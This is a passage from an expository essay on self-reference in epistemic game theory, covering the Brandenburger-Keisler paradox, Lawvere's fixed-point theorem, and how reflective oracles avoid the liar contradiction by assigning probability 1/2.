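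Allowing players to be unsure of their own beliefs, as Lederman does, doesn't avoid the paradox. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares the paradox with G. E. Moore's sentence "it is raining but I don't believe it", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly believe. Showing that Moore's sentence is unbelievable requires assuming that people believe they have the beliefs they have. Yamada shows that Ann's belief is impossible even without this assumption, provided her beliefs are consistent.

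### Why Theorems A and B are unaffected

Neither theorem requires a model that contains every possible belief. Each takes a belief system as given and shows what follows if the players know certain things at some state. The four-state example of uneven matching pennies contains no type of Row who is certain that Column will show heads, although one of Column's types shows heads. A complete model would need such a type of Row, but the proof of Theorem A does not refer to one.

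Brandenburger and Keisler mention two theories that need complete models, neither of which is Nash equilibrium. In one, players try to interpret surprising earlier moves as rational, so each move must, wherever possible, have a type whose beliefs would justify it. In the other, players repeatedly discard actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Even these theories can avoid the paradox by restricting the statements that players can assume. For example, Brandenburger and Keisler show that complete models exist for a language without "not". That language can't define the set *D*, though it can define the opposite of *D*.

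The theorem matters more if we think players should be able to use the same tools as the analysts who study them. In that case, there are statements that players can consider but never assume. Aumann and Brandenburger treat belief systems mainly as a tool for the analyst and see no need for the players to think about the model at all. By contrast, any program with a reflective oracle can query it about any program, including the liar, and the oracle must return an answer.

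### How the oracle avoids the same contradiction

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) explains what the two kinds of self-reference have in common. It shows that the argument about Ann and Bob is a two-person version of a result that the mathematician William Lawvere published in 1969. Lawvere's result applies to a collection of objects in which each object assigns a value to every object in the collection. If every possible assignment is made by some object, then any rule for changing values must leave at least one value unchanged.

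To prove it, take any rule that maps values to values, and consider the assignment that gives each object the result of applying the rule to the value that object assigns to itself. Some object must make this assignment. The value this object assigns to itself therefore equals the result of applying the rule to that value, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

If the only values are true and false, "not" changes both of them, so no such collection can exist, which leads to the contradiction about Ann and Bob. With the remaining operations, making more parts of a true statement true can't make the statement false. Operations of this kind always leave some value unchanged, which is why complete models are possible in the restricted language.

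A reflective oracle still allows "not" but uses probabilities as values. Since "not" exchanges 0 and 1, it turns a probability *v* of outputting 1 into 1 − *v*. These are equal only when *v* is 1/2, so the liar outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) uses this idea to construct a program with two inputs that can imitate any program that takes one number and outputs 0 or 1 with the help of the oracle. For each such program, some value of the first input makes Eisenstat's program behave with the same probabilities. Suppose we try to defeat it with a new program, which gives Eisenstat's program the same number for both inputs and reverses the output. Some first input *i* must make Eisenstat's program imitate this new one. When both inputs are *i*, Eisenstat's program and its reversal therefore output 1 with the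 same probability, which must be 1/2.

Ordinary programs that always stop can't do this. Alan Turing's universal program can imitate every other program, but it runs forever when the program it imitates does. Eisenstat's program always produces an output, which is sometimes random.

Probabilities alone would not be enough to avoid the contradiction. For example, a rule that replaces every probability up to and including 1/2 with 1, and every higher one with 0, leaves no probability unchanged. To apply this rule to its own behaviour, a program would have to detect a probability of exactly 1/2, which the oracle's answers never allow.
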